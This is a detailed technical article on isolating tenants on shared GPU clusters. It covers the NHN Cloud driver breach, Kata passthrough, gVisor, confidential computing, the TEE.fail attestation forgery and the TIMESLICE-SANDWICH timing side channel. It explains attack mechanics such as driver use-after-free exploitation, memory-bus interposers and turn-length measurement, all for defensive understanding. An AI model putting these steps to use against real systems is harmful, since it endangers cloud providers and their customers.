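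NHN Cloud has confirmed no leak of personal information. Model weights and source code are not personal information, so a customer could have lost both even if the company's statement is accurate. Some press accounts go beyond the statement, in opposite directions. According to one headline for *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the provider reported that no data was stolen, while Faisal writes that the content of customers' services "had been exposed". A report by the Chinese news outlet The Paper, which appeared as 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), describes that content as at risk of exposure, which fits the known facts better.

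A customer's logs may not show whether its data was stolen. Traffic to one of the two addresses could be stolen data leaving or malware fetching its instructions. KBY Technologies cautions that the attackers may have used other servers, so a log without either address doesn't rule out theft. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can also read a virtual machine's memory from outside, which leaves no trace in the customer's own logs.

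As of 8 December, nobody had publicly identified the attackers or their aims, according to *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026).

### Why the driver is exposed

A container with a GPU can send commands directly to the driver through the ioctl system call, so any cluster that gives GPUs to ordinary containers has the weakness that NHN Cloud describes. Each command consists of a number and the address of a block of parameters in the calling program's memory. The driver copies that block into the kernel, checks it and acts on it. Some parameters are the addresses of further blocks, whose format depends on the command.

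The commands also create state that persists between them, which is harder to handle correctly than a simple request and reply. A program uses them to create a context, reserve GPU memory, map that memory to certain addresses, and open a queue for work. The driver keeps a record of each, and later commands refer to it. The driver has to track which records depend on which and delete them in a safe order, even if two threads send conflicting commands at the same moment or the program crashes halfway.

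One common mistake in this bookkeeping is a use-after-free. The driver deletes a record and returns its memory to the kernel, but another part of the driver keeps the old address. The attacker then gets the kernel to fill that memory with data the attacker has chosen. When the driver next uses the old address, it treats this data as its own record, and the attacker may be able to make the driver write to memory it should not modify.

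Such a mistake in an ordinary program would compromise only that program, but the GPU driver runs inside the host kernel, where code can change anything on the node, including the kernel's record of each process's account and restrictions. An attacker who controls the kernel controls every ordinary container on the node. Dividing the GPU doesn't help, because a single driver serves every GPU and every MIG partition on the node. Running the container under a non-root account doesn't help either, because the driver by default lets every account open its main device files.

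KBY Technologies calls this a plausible route from a container to a host but says its sources do not confirm that it was used at NHN Cloud. Besides using commands, researchers have reached driver bugs through bit flips in GPU memory.

### How often NVIDIA repairs the driver

NVIDIA published at least five rounds of fixes for its driver and vGPU software between the summer of 2025 and September 2026. The table lists three. The totals include Windows-only flaws, so they overstate the number that affect a Kubernetes node, which normally runs Linux.

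| Bulletin | Flaws fixed | One of the flaws | Fixed Linux drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6 | A hostile virtual machine could attack the vGPU software on the host | 535.274.02, 570.195.03, 580.95.05 |
| May 2026 | 14 | Use-after-free in the Linux driver, severity 8.8 | 535.309.01, 580.159.03, 595.71.05 |
| September 2026 | 114 | Critical flaw in the Linux vGPU manager, severity 9.9 | 615.71.09 and others |

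The October figures come from *Security Bulletin* (2025), an unofficial copy of NVIDIA's notice, and from heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. In August 2025, GCVE had already listed a flaw that let a hostile virtual machine overflow a buffer in the same vGPU software. NVIDIA issued another driver bulletin in January 2026, which a user copied to a photography forum as *Security Bulletin*.

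The most serious flaw in Nvidia's May 2026 driver release was a use-after-free in the Linux driver. ADGM passed on a warning from the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council that an attacker might use it to gain privileges and run code. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in that release, most of high severity. Another of them, in the part of the driver that runs in the kernel, gave a user improper access to GPU resources. CISA knew of no exploitation at the time but rated the possible technical impact as total, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026).

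The bulletin of 30 September covers many more flaws than the five that the breach reports mention. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the driver alone, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium severity. They include reads and writes outside the intended memory, use-after-frees, integer overflows (a number grows too large for its field and wraps round to a small one), and missing access checks. Depending on the flaw, an attacker might run code, gain privileges, read or alter data, or crash the system.

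The other 16 flaws were in the vGPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) highlights one with a severity of 9.9 in the vGPU manager, which runs on the host. Moving each tenant's driver into a virtual machine therefore removes a large target from the host, but with vGPU the manager remains there as a smaller target.

The number of flaws rose from 14 to 114 in four months, but the count depends on how hard people searched and how NVIDIA grouped what they found. Some of the flaws may be years old, so the rise doesn't show that the driver became eight times worse. A flaw can also have a high severity score without anyone having a working attack, and when heise reported on the October 2025 fixes, it knew of no attacks in use. NHN Cloud's account is more serious evidence because it describes attackers using the driver against a live service.

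### Why GPU nodes run old drivers

Driver flaws are usually scored as having a local attack vector, which means the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Every tenant of a shared GPU node meets this requirement by starting a pod, so it isn't the obstacle it would be on a personal computer.

In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator asks whether a local flaw has to be patched on a financial-sector customer's network that has no outside connection. An employee, or an image brought in from outside, could still attack the driver on such a network, although isolation keeps out strangers and makes it hard to send stolen data out.

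In the same post, the operator lists what appear to be eleven servers running five different driver versions. Going by the fixed versions in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), only three had the May fix. Every update there must go through an offline transfer and a formal change procedure, so the operator wanted to know the exact requirement before scheduling any work.

Updating a GPU driver is more disruptive than updating most software, even on a cluster with internet access. The kernel cannot unload the old driver while a program is using a GPU, so the administrator first has to stop Kubernetes from placing new pods on the node, then drain it by moving the running work elsewhere or waiting for it to finish. The administrator can then replace the driver, reboot if necessary, and check that the GPUs work again. NVIDIA's GPU Operator can automate much of this, but it doesn't shorten the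 wait for running jobs to finish.

A model server is fairly easy to move if the cluster has spare GPUs, because another copy can answer requests in the meantime. A large training job is harder to move because it runs on many nodes at once and its processes exchange results at every step, so removing one node normally stops the whole job. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If a job on 512 GPUs saves a checkpoint once an hour, a stop at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 256 GPU-hours. Updating 64 nodes one after the other could repeat that loss many times. Saving a checkpoint just before each stop avoids most of the loss, but the job still has to restart, so operators may be tempted to wait until it ends, which can take weeks.

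Software versions add to the delay. A framework such as PyTorch, which researchers use to write and train models, comes in builds for particular CUDA releases, and each CUDA release requires a minimum driver version. New drivers normally still run programs from older CUDA releases, so a fix within the same driver branch (a series of versions that NVIDIA maintains together) rarely causes trouble. Updating is harder once NVIDIA stops fixing a branch. NVIDIA released a fix for the 570 branch in October 2025, but its May 2026 fixes covered only 535, 580 and 595. The operator in the forum post had a server with H100 GPUs on 575, which was also missing from the May list. To fix the vulnerability there, the operator would have to change branches and retest every workload on the machine.

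Several other programs also depend on the driver version. Containers started before the update must restart to get the matching driver libraries. On machines that connect their GPUs through NVIDIA's switch chips, the software that manages the switches must also match the driver version. gVisor users may have to wait longer, until its developers add support for the new driver.

Operators can rarely update everything at once. OSG, a consortium that pools computing power for research, advised its members in OSG (2026) to start with shared GPU machines and systems that run untrusted or outside workloads, and warned that some updates would require restarts or reboots. Until a node is updated, the operator can keep untrusted tenants off it and limit its outgoing connections. Customers who rent GPUs cannot take these steps on the provider's machines, but KBY Technologies suggests asking the provider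 in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs driver patches.

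## One virtual machine per pod: Kata Containers, passthrough and confidential computing

A provider can keep GPU driver flaws out of a node's shared kernel by running each pod in its own virtual machine and loading the driver there. Landon Clipp, a software engineer formerly at the GPU cloud company Lambda, built such a service and described it in KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (March 2026). Customers supply a container image and choose how many GPUs it gets. Clipp thinks this suits inference best, because a team can run a model without managing servers or signing a multi-million-dollar contract for a cluster.

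### How a pod gets its own machine

Clipp's service uses Kata Containers, an open-source runtime that starts a small virtual machine for each pod and runs the pod's containers inside it. The QEMU hypervisor emulates the virtual machine's hardware. The tenant's pod specification differs from an ordinary one only in the runtime it specifies.

The host must first release the GPU from NVIDIA's driver and bind it to VFIO, the part of the Linux kernel that QEMU uses to assign devices to virtual machines. When the pod arrives, the Kata runtime looks up its GPU in the host's Container Device Interface (CDI) files and starts QEMU with that device attached, as Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* explains. An agent inside the virtual machine then connects the GPU to the right container. The NVIDIA driver runs in the virtual machine's kernel.

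Kata can also use vGPU, but passthrough bypasses NVIDIA's vGPU manager on the host, according to Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*. Tenants of a passthrough service therefore cannot attack that manager, but the provider can rent out only whole GPUs.

Large cloud companies are also putting containers in virtual machines. AWS introduced a service for this in November 2026, according to *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols links the demand to AI agents.

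### What an attacker can still reach

With the driver and the Container Toolkit inside the tenant's virtual machine, the attacker's next target is the hypervisor. QEMU emulates disks, network cards and other devices, and must process whatever the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) sends them. A bug in this emulation can let the guest run code in the QEMU process on the host. The breach at NHN Cloud showed that providers can't assume hypervisors are out of attackers' reach.

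GPU hardware can force a provider to choose a larger hypervisor than it would like. In *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (2025), Burak Yucesoy and Benjamin Satzger of Ubicloud, an open-source cloud platform, describe starting with Cloud Hypervisor, a leaner alternative to QEMU. NVIDIA's B200 appeared healthy in the virtual machine, but CUDA would not start. CUDA needed the GPU to sit behind a PCIe bridge, as it does on a physical server, and Cloud Hypervisor could not imitate that layout. They switched to QEMU, which could. QEMU's flexibility comes from a large body of code, which gives an attacker more places to look for a bug.

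Passthrough also gives the tenant direct control of the GPU, with no provider software checking the commands. The GPU has small processors that run firmware, and a tenant who managed to alter that firmware could leave malicious code for the next tenant. Secure boot, which *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes for the H100 generation, makes the GPU reject firmware that NVIDIA has not authenticated, but authentic firmware can still contain bugs. CLASTIX's *GPU-Based CaaS, Platform Engineering, and the Future of Multi-Tenancy* (2025), which summarizes Clipp's design, lists firmware safeguards and "GPU leases" meant to make GPUs safe to reuse. Whatever safeguards it uses, the provider has to reset the GPU and clear its memory before another tenant gets it.

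The IOMMU keeps a tenant's GPU out of the host's main memory, but two devices behind the same PCIe switch can sometimes exchange data without going through the IOMMU. The operator has to configure the switch to send such traffic through the IOMMU.

The tenants still share a cluster network. Clipp restricts it with Cilium, networking software that applies rules to a pod's Kubernetes identity. Rules based on network addresses are more fragile, because an address can pass from one tenant's pod to another's.

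### NVIDIA's tools expect a driver on the host

Clipp found that NVIDIA's GPU Operator does not work in this setup. The standard tools detect GPUs by querying the GPU driver on the host, but a host that has assigned its GPUs to VFIO has no such driver running. Kubernetes therefore lists a machine with eight GPUs as having none.

Clipp solved this by scanning the PCI bus, where each device's maker and model can be read even if no driver is loaded. The software writes a CDI description of the GPUs it finds so that Kubernetes can assign them. It also has to account for how the GPUs are physically connected, which differs between Supermicro's HGX servers and NVIDIA's DGX systems.

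The GPU Operator has had some support for passthrough for years, so Clipp's criticism applies mainly to its standard setup. When configured for passthrough, the Operator by default installs a component that binds GPUs to VFIO and a separate device plugin that advertises them, according to Cozystack's *Running VMs with GPU Passthrough and vGPU*. Its Kata support was more limited. In July 2024 it allowed only one GPU per container and did not support upgrading an existing cluster, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers*.

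Rafay's *Advancing GPU Scheduling and Isolation in Kubernetes* (March 2026) reported that NVIDIA had since worked with the Confidential Containers community, discussed below, to bring GPU support to Kata. The Kata project now automatically builds and tests a complete reference system for GPU passthrough. Someone starting today would probably need to write much less of this software than Clipp did.

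### Dividing NVLink between tenants

An HGX server has eight GPUs on one board, connected by NVLink through switch chips called NVSwitches. Any GPU can exchange data with any other at full speed, which suits one large job but is dangerous if the GPUs are assigned to different customers. Passthrough does not solve this, because NVLink traffic bypasses the host's PCIe bus and IOMMU.

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager configures the switches. If one tenant rents all eight GPUs, the provider can give the switches to that tenant's virtual machine and let Fabric Manager run there. Tenants who each rent a single GPU can do without NVLink. In all other cases, someone trusted has to run Fabric Manager for all tenants. Clipp put it in a separate service machine that the provider controls, while Ubicloud runs it on the host.

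When a customer asks for two GPUs, Ubicloud's system picks a free pair and has Fabric Manager activate it as a partition. Fabric Manager sets the switches so that the two GPUs can reach each other but no other GPUs. The system then attaches the pair to a new virtual machine and starts it. When the customer leaves, the system dissolves the partition.

NVIDIA fixes the possible partitions in advance. An eight-GPU server has 15: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. These fixed partitions can leave capacity unused. If one customer rents GPU 1 and another rents GPU 5, the server has six free GPUs but cannot offer a partition of four, because each four-GPU partition contains an occupied GPU. A provider can avoid this by placing both customers in the same half of the server.

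Fabric Manager also numbers the GPUs differently from the PCI bus. A provider that confuses the two numbering schemes could attach one GPU to a customer's machine but open the NVLink connections of another.

Updates are harder as well, because the driver version in each virtual machine must exactly match the Fabric Manager version. A small mismatch can stop CUDA from starting or disable NVLink. To install a driver fix, the provider has to update Fabric Manager and all the virtual machines that use it at the same time. Kata makes this a little easier, since the provider normally builds the virtual machine's system image and the tenant supplies only the container.

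The service machine is an attractive target because an attacker who controlled it could connect one tenant's GPUs to another's. Separate routes also do not guarantee secrecy when tenants share NVLink hardware, because researchers have found timing leaks in it.

Operators no longer have to build all of this themselves. Kubernetes' DRA driver for NVIDIA GPUs can now manage Fabric Manager partitions on supported servers, according to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*.

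### Why large machines took half an hour to start

Clipp's virtual machines with eight GPUs initially took over 30 minutes to boot, which wasted at least four GPU-hours per start. The delay is also a serious problem for inference, where a provider may need another model server within minutes when traffic rises.

Ubicloud had the same problem and traced it to the way a GPU exposes its memory to the rest of the computer. Each B200 has a 256 GB address window for this, so a machine with eight needs about 2 TB of address space. Older versions of QEMU set up these windows so slowly that booting took several minutes or, in extreme cases, more than an hour. QEMU 10.1 fixed this. Providers who cannot upgrade can turn off direct mapping of the windows, which has little or no measurable effect on most AI workloads.

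Main memory can cause a separate delay. A passthrough device may write to any part of the virtual machine's memory at any time, so the host has to reserve all of it before the machine starts. The host also clears the memory so that the new tenant cannot read what the previous one left. In tests reported in *Slow VFIO guest startup*, a virtual machine with 1.2 TB of memory took 6 seconds to prepare without a passthrough device and 253 seconds with one, mostly because the host had to clear the memory.

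Clipp reduced the boot time to minutes by using a newer kernel, cold plugging the GPUs and adopting IOMMUFD. Cold plugging means attaching the GPUs before the virtual machine starts instead of while it runs. IOMMUFD is a newer Linux interface that QEMU uses to set what memory a device may access. It handles each device separately instead of in groups, as the older interface did, according to QEMU's *IOMMUFD BACKEND usage with VFIO*.

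### The case for and against gVisor

gVisor, Google's sandbox, avoids all of this because it forwards GPU commands to a driver that stays on the host. It needs no virtual machine with passthrough, and its developers say it adds negligible overhead.

Clipp nevertheless concluded that gVisor doesn't work for GPU workloads, because Google has to update it for every driver release and it supports only a few GPU models.

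gVisor's own documentation largely confirms these facts. It requires an exact match with a supported driver version, and its developers add and drop versions as Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, does. Users can force gVisor to treat an unknown driver as a known one, but the developers reject bug reports from anyone who does. In April 2025 the package documentation on pkg.go.dev listed five supported GPUs: the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100. Others from the same generations will probably work, but the list has no GPU from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. gVisor also does not expose the device files that MIG uses, and it lacks integration with the standard Kubernetes device plugin, so it may not work outside GKE.

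Google sells GPU sandboxes based on gVisor on GKE, so "doesn't work" is too strong there, but it is a reasonable verdict for an independent provider with the newest GPUs. Google may also get help with the updates, because it announced on 5 November 2026 that CNCF had accepted gVisor into its programme for early-stage projects (Bradstock, 2026, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*).

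The security difference matters more for hostile tenants. gVisor blocks driver commands that it does not support, so an attacker cannot exploit bugs in those commands. If the bug is in a command that normal CUDA programs need, gVisor forwards the malicious command to the host's driver, whereas Kata with passthrough confines the attack to one tenant's virtual machine. gVisor's developers acknowledge this limit and tell users to install driver updates promptly whether or not they use the sandbox.

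gVisor is still useful against other attacks. A flaw in a Python library or an ordinary Linux system call is at least as likely a way into a model server as a driver bug, and gVisor protects the host from many of those. It suits a company that wants an extra barrier around its own researchers' code better than a provider that rents GPUs to strangers.

### When the tenant does not trust the operator

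Kata protects the host and other tenants from a malicious pod, but it does not protect the pod from the host. The hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory, so a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor could copy the model weights and prompts stored there.

Some customers now want protection from their cloud provider. Glen Messenger, a product manager for GKE, says in KubeFM's *AI, Trust, and the Future of GKE* (2026) that customers who have spent billions of dollars training models want to hide the weights from hackers, their own administrators and Google. They also want proof that the protection works. Google had to change GKE's architecture substantially to provide this.

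The technology for this is confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects files on disk and traffic on a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps that decrypted data inside a protected area that the operator's software can't read.

### From an encrypted machine to the release of the weights

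On the main processor, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can encrypt a whole virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware also computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the virtual machine loads. A modified kernel, for example, produces a different fingerprint.

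The GPU then starts in confidential mode, checks its own firmware and blocks the host from its protected memory. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with these keys and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can access. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally, so anyone who reads the buffer sees only ciphertext. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted, as is NVLink traffic between GPUs on Blackwell.

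Attestation is meant to prevent a dishonest operator from starting an ordinary virtual machine and claiming that it is a confidential one. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the GPU signs a report about its own state. A verifier that the customer trusts checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the expected value.

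The verifier releases the key to the model weights only after this step. The weights are encrypted until then, so the operator can store and copy the file but can't use it. The virtual machine decrypts them in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU through the encrypted path.

Kubernetes complicates confidential computing because the operator controls the API server, which decides what runs where. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system of the same name, by the company Confidential.ai, that treats the API server as untrusted. When C8s attests whole nodes, a program on each node checks every container image against a signed list, so the node won't run a malicious container even if a hijacked API server requests it. C8s also keeps the decryption keys out of Kubernetes' own secret store, which administrators can often read.

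C8s can attest either a whole node or each pod. With node-level attestation, the containers on a node share one kernel inside the encrypted machine. This is fine for a single customer but leaves only container isolation between rival tenants. Confidential Containers, an open-source project built around Kata, gives each pod its own encrypted virtual machine and its own attestation. This suits a shared cluster better, though customers have to adapt to a special runtime.

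Confidential computing doesn't fix ordinary software bugs. If an attacker can take over a model server with a malformed request, their code runs inside the protected area and can read the weights. The operator can still switch the machine off, and timing side channels remain possible.

### What confidential computing costs

Confidential mode usually slows workloads only slightly, but the wrong software settings can slow them a lot. The most detailed figures for Blackwell come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares confidential and ordinary virtual machines on one server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

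| Workload | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% in the main test |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13%, or 24% for one model with 8-bit numbers |

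The GPU itself calculates as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each time the processor submits work to the GPU, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. If a decode step needs n submissions, the extra time is roughly

n × 12 microseconds.

In one test, the model server vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, for an expected delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51, so each step took about 50% longer. The delay is fixed, so it matters less when larger batches make the steps longer. Software can also reduce the delay by recording a series of CUDA kernels and submitting it as one unit, which cut the slowdown in a synthetic test from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

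The unpatched single-GPU server was slow for a related reason. Normally, the server copies each new token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next. Confidential mode made the server wait for the copy, so the GPU sat idle. A patch moves the copying to a separate thread. In a single-GPU test, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without encryption. The table alone does not prove that the patch removed the whole slowdown, because the patched and unpatched rows come from different models, and a fixed delay slows a larger model proportionally less.

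When a workload uses several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that software cannot remove. The GPUs exchange a lot of data during prefill and much less during each decode step. Prefill therefore takes up a smaller share of the total time when answers are long, which is why the slowdown in one series of tests fell from about 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers, though repeated runs at the longer length gave about 3%. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data throughout.

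Large training jobs face a bigger obstacle because confidential mode blocks direct RDMA transfers between a GPU and the network card. Data for another node has to pass through the processor and the bounce buffers instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. A future standard called TDISP should let the GPU and network card join the protected area directly, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not support it yet.

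### Which GPUs and clusters support it

Hopper, which includes the H100, was the first GPU family with confidential computing, and Blackwell has it too. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an H100 also needs a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP and a hypervisor that supports them, so a provider with older servers would have to replace more than the GPUs.

Kubernetes users can get this through Confidential Containers. In November 2025 Superuser, the OpenInfra community's magazine, presented NVIDIA's GPU Operator and CDI as a way to run ordinary, Kata and confidential pods with the same workflow. Some lower layers were less finished. According to Red Hat's *qemu-kvm rpm*, in early 2026 Kata still carried two temporary patches from AMD to make GPU passthrough work with SEV-SNP, because QEMU had no permanent fix yet.

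It is less clear whether confidential computing now works with MIG, which would let several customers have protected shares of one GPU. NVIDIA has planned for the combination, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites a patent document on confidential computing with "multi-instancing" of processors, but a patent document does not show that any product supports it. Asad and Grunseid switched confidential mode on for whole GPUs and tested no MIG partitions. Operators should assume that a confidential tenant needs a whole GPU unless NVIDIA confirms support for their exact GPU and driver. Even if the combination works, encryption would not necessarily stop the timing leak through MIG's cache, because that leak does not require reading any data.

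### TEE.fail and the limits of attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestation. The attack, TEE.fail, records memory traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the server. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

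The memory traffic is encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees the same ciphertext twice at an address knows that the data was the same, even without being able to decrypt it. Older Intel processors for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Manufacturers accepted the weaker method to protect the much larger memory of a server.

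The researchers used this to steal the key behind Intel's attestation reports. When the processor signs something, it reads values from a table, and which entries it reads depends on the secret key. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the processor filled the table, then worked out the key by watching which entries it read during a single signature. The server had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted.

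With that key, an attacker can sign a report stating that any computer is running a genuine confidential virtual machine. The GPU's attestation did not prevent this, because the researchers could present a valid NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They had not broken the GPU's encryption, but a customer who trusted the forged reports would have sent the weights to an unprotected machine.

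The researchers also used TEE.fail to extract a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, even with an added feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. That feature doesn't protect against someone who reads the memory connection directly. Two similar attacks had appeared weeks earlier, according to The Hacker News (2025), but TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

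Neither manufacturer plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. Intel's list of affected processors includes Xeon 6, the family in the server that Asad and Grunseid tested. Intel has told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

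TEE.fail requires the attacker to install hardware in a server and control its operating system, so the threat comes from whoever owns the server or can open it. Confidential computing still offers more protection than Kata alone against other tenants, remote hackers, and administrators who have passwords but no access to the building.

*C8s* therefore assumes that the company housing the machine will not tamper with it, but treats the hypervisor as hostile. A large cloud provider usually both houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, so the customer trusts its data-centre staff but not its software administrators. That can be reasonable where the provider guards its buildings closely and few employees can touch a server. It is much harder to justify with a small GPU company that rents space in someone else's building, or with a marketplace where anyone can offer a machine.

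Customers can reduce the risk by checking both that a processor is genuine and where it is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only machines that can prove they are in a secure cloud facility, or only individual processors on an approved list. An attacker then couldn't obtain the weights just by stealing a key from a server elsewhere. Several blockchain projects that had relied on attestation from strangers' machines are now introducing such checks.

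## Tenants taking turns on one GPU: the TIMESLICE-SANDWICH attack

Passthrough normally gives each tenant a whole GPU, which is wasteful for a small model that answers a few requests a minute. Many operators instead let several pods share one GPU through time-slicing. Time-slicing requires no special hardware, only a change to the device plugin's settings. AWS recommends it for inference services that sit idle between requests and for developers who share a GPU while writing and testing code.

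Pods on a time-sliced GPU can easily interfere with each other. Researchers have also found that a tenant can work out what a neighbour is running by measuring how long the neighbour's turns last.

### Four pods on one 80 GB GPU

Suppose four pods share an 80 GB GPU that the device plugin advertises as four replicas. If each pod runs a model server that uses 18 GB, the servers need 72 GB in total, so they all fit in the GPU's memory.

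Then the fourth tenant switches to a larger model that needs 26 GB, which fills the GPU's memory. When the first tenant's server needs another 2 GB for a long prompt, it gets an out-of-memory error and may crash, although it was using less than a quarter of the GPU's memory. The fourth tenant broke no rule, because Kubernetes tracks how many GPU replicas are allocated but doesn't limit how much memory each one uses.

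Default settings can have the same effect. The model server vLLM normally reserves about 90% of a GPU's memory when it starts. On this GPU that is 72 GB, so the first pod to start would leave 8 GB for the other three. The operator may also struggle to identify the pod responsible, because NVIDIA's monitoring software cannot attribute GPU use to individual containers while time-slicing is on.

Computing time is no better protected. If all four pods are busy with one process each, a calculation that takes one second on an idle GPU takes about four. According to NVIDIA, a tenant who requests two replicas gets no extra time and only uses up two places in Kubernetes' count. AWS advises operators to reject such requests.

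A crash usually does less damage than a greedy pod. Each pod has its own context on the GPU, so if a CUDA kernel reads a bad address, the driver can normally end that pod's program and free its memory while the other three pods keep running. But NVIDIA does not guarantee fault isolation, and some errors leave the GPU unusable until the driver resets it. All four pods then lose their data in GPU memory. A model server must reload its model, and a training job must resume from its last checkpoint.

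Dynamic Resource Allocation offers a newer form of time-slicing that lets tenants choose short, medium or long turns. Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* lists this as an early test feature that is off by default. It doesn't isolate memory either. Dynamic Resource Allocation claims work only within one namespace, so unrelated tenants are more likely to share a GPU through the device plugin, which has no such restriction.

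### What changes with MPS

Under MPS the administrator can cap each pod's memory. In the example above, a cap of 20 GB would have stopped the fourth tenant's larger model from loading, without affecting the other tenants.

Crashes are a bigger problem, however, because a fatal GPU fault in one pod forces the other three to exit too. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the MPS server reports the fault to every program on that GPU without identifying which one caused it, and it accepts no new programs there until all of them have exited.

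The fault can also reach a GPU that the crashing program never used. Suppose program A runs on GPU 0, B on GPUs 0 and 1, and C on GPU 1. If A causes a fatal fault, C has to exit too, because B uses both GPUs.

Abruptly killing a program while it has work on the GPU can also hang or corrupt other programs sharing that GPU. This matters in Kubernetes because nodes routinely kill containers that exceed their main-memory limit. NVIDIA provides a command that removes a program safely, but someone has to run it before the program is killed. An older edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommended MPS only for cooperating processes that act as a single application. The current edition has dropped that advice, but Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* still describes MPS as a tool for cooperating workloads.

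### How the attacker measures a neighbour's turn

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) showed that time-slicing itself leaks information. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and the right to run CUDA programs on the victim's GPU, which every pod on a time-sliced GPU has.

The GPU's scheduler lets one program run for a short turn, then switches to the next. NVIDIA doesn't publish the length of these turns, so the researchers measured it. They ran a CUDA kernel that only counted through an empty loop, and used CUDA's timing functions to record the time before and after the loop. The difference includes any turns that other programs had in between. The GPU's internal clock would not have worked, because on some GPUs it stops while another program has its turn.

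When the loop lasted about 2 milliseconds or less, it took the same time with or without a neighbour. At 2.1 milliseconds the measured time jumped because the loop no longer fitted into one turn. The GPU paused it, ran the neighbour's work and then resumed the loop. The researchers found the same limit of about 2 milliseconds on all three GPU models they tested.

That limit is a maximum. A program that finishes its work early gives up the rest of its turn, so the length of the turn depends on what the program is doing. To measure it, the attacker uses a loop slightly longer than one turn. With a loop of 2.5 milliseconds, the attacker gets a first turn of about 2.1 milliseconds and a second of about 0.4, with one turn of the victim's sandwiched between them. Switching adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If v is the length of the victim's turn, the measured time is about

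2.5 + v + 0.2 milliseconds.

A reading of 3.2 milliseconds therefore means the victim's turn lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. The attacker repeats the measurement thousands of times to record how the victim's work rises and falls. The method is less exact when a piece of the victim's work takes longer than 2 milliseconds, because the GPU splits it and the attacker may measure either part.

Most earlier timing attacks on GPUs relied on the attacker and victim competing for a particular component, usually a cache. The empty loop uses almost no memory or cache because the attacker only measures how long the victim had the GPU. Dividing the cache between tenants would therefore not stop the attack, and monitoring for unusual numbers of cache misses would probably not detect it either.

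### What the researchers could identify

In the first test, the victim was training an image-recognition network, and the attacker tried to identify which of 20 well-known designs it used. The sequence of turns on the GPU depends on how many layers a network has and how wide they are. The attacker recorded these sequences for all 20 designs, trained a small neural network to recognise the designs from them, and then applied it to new recordings of the victim.

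The attacker's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.4%, compared with about 5% for guessing. The score hardly changed when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used, so the pattern comes mostly from the network's design, not its data. The attack does not recover the weights, and it can only choose among designs the attacker has already recorded.

The second victim was the Chrome browser, which uses the GPU to draw web pages. The attacker picked the right site out of 200 in 92.1% of cases.

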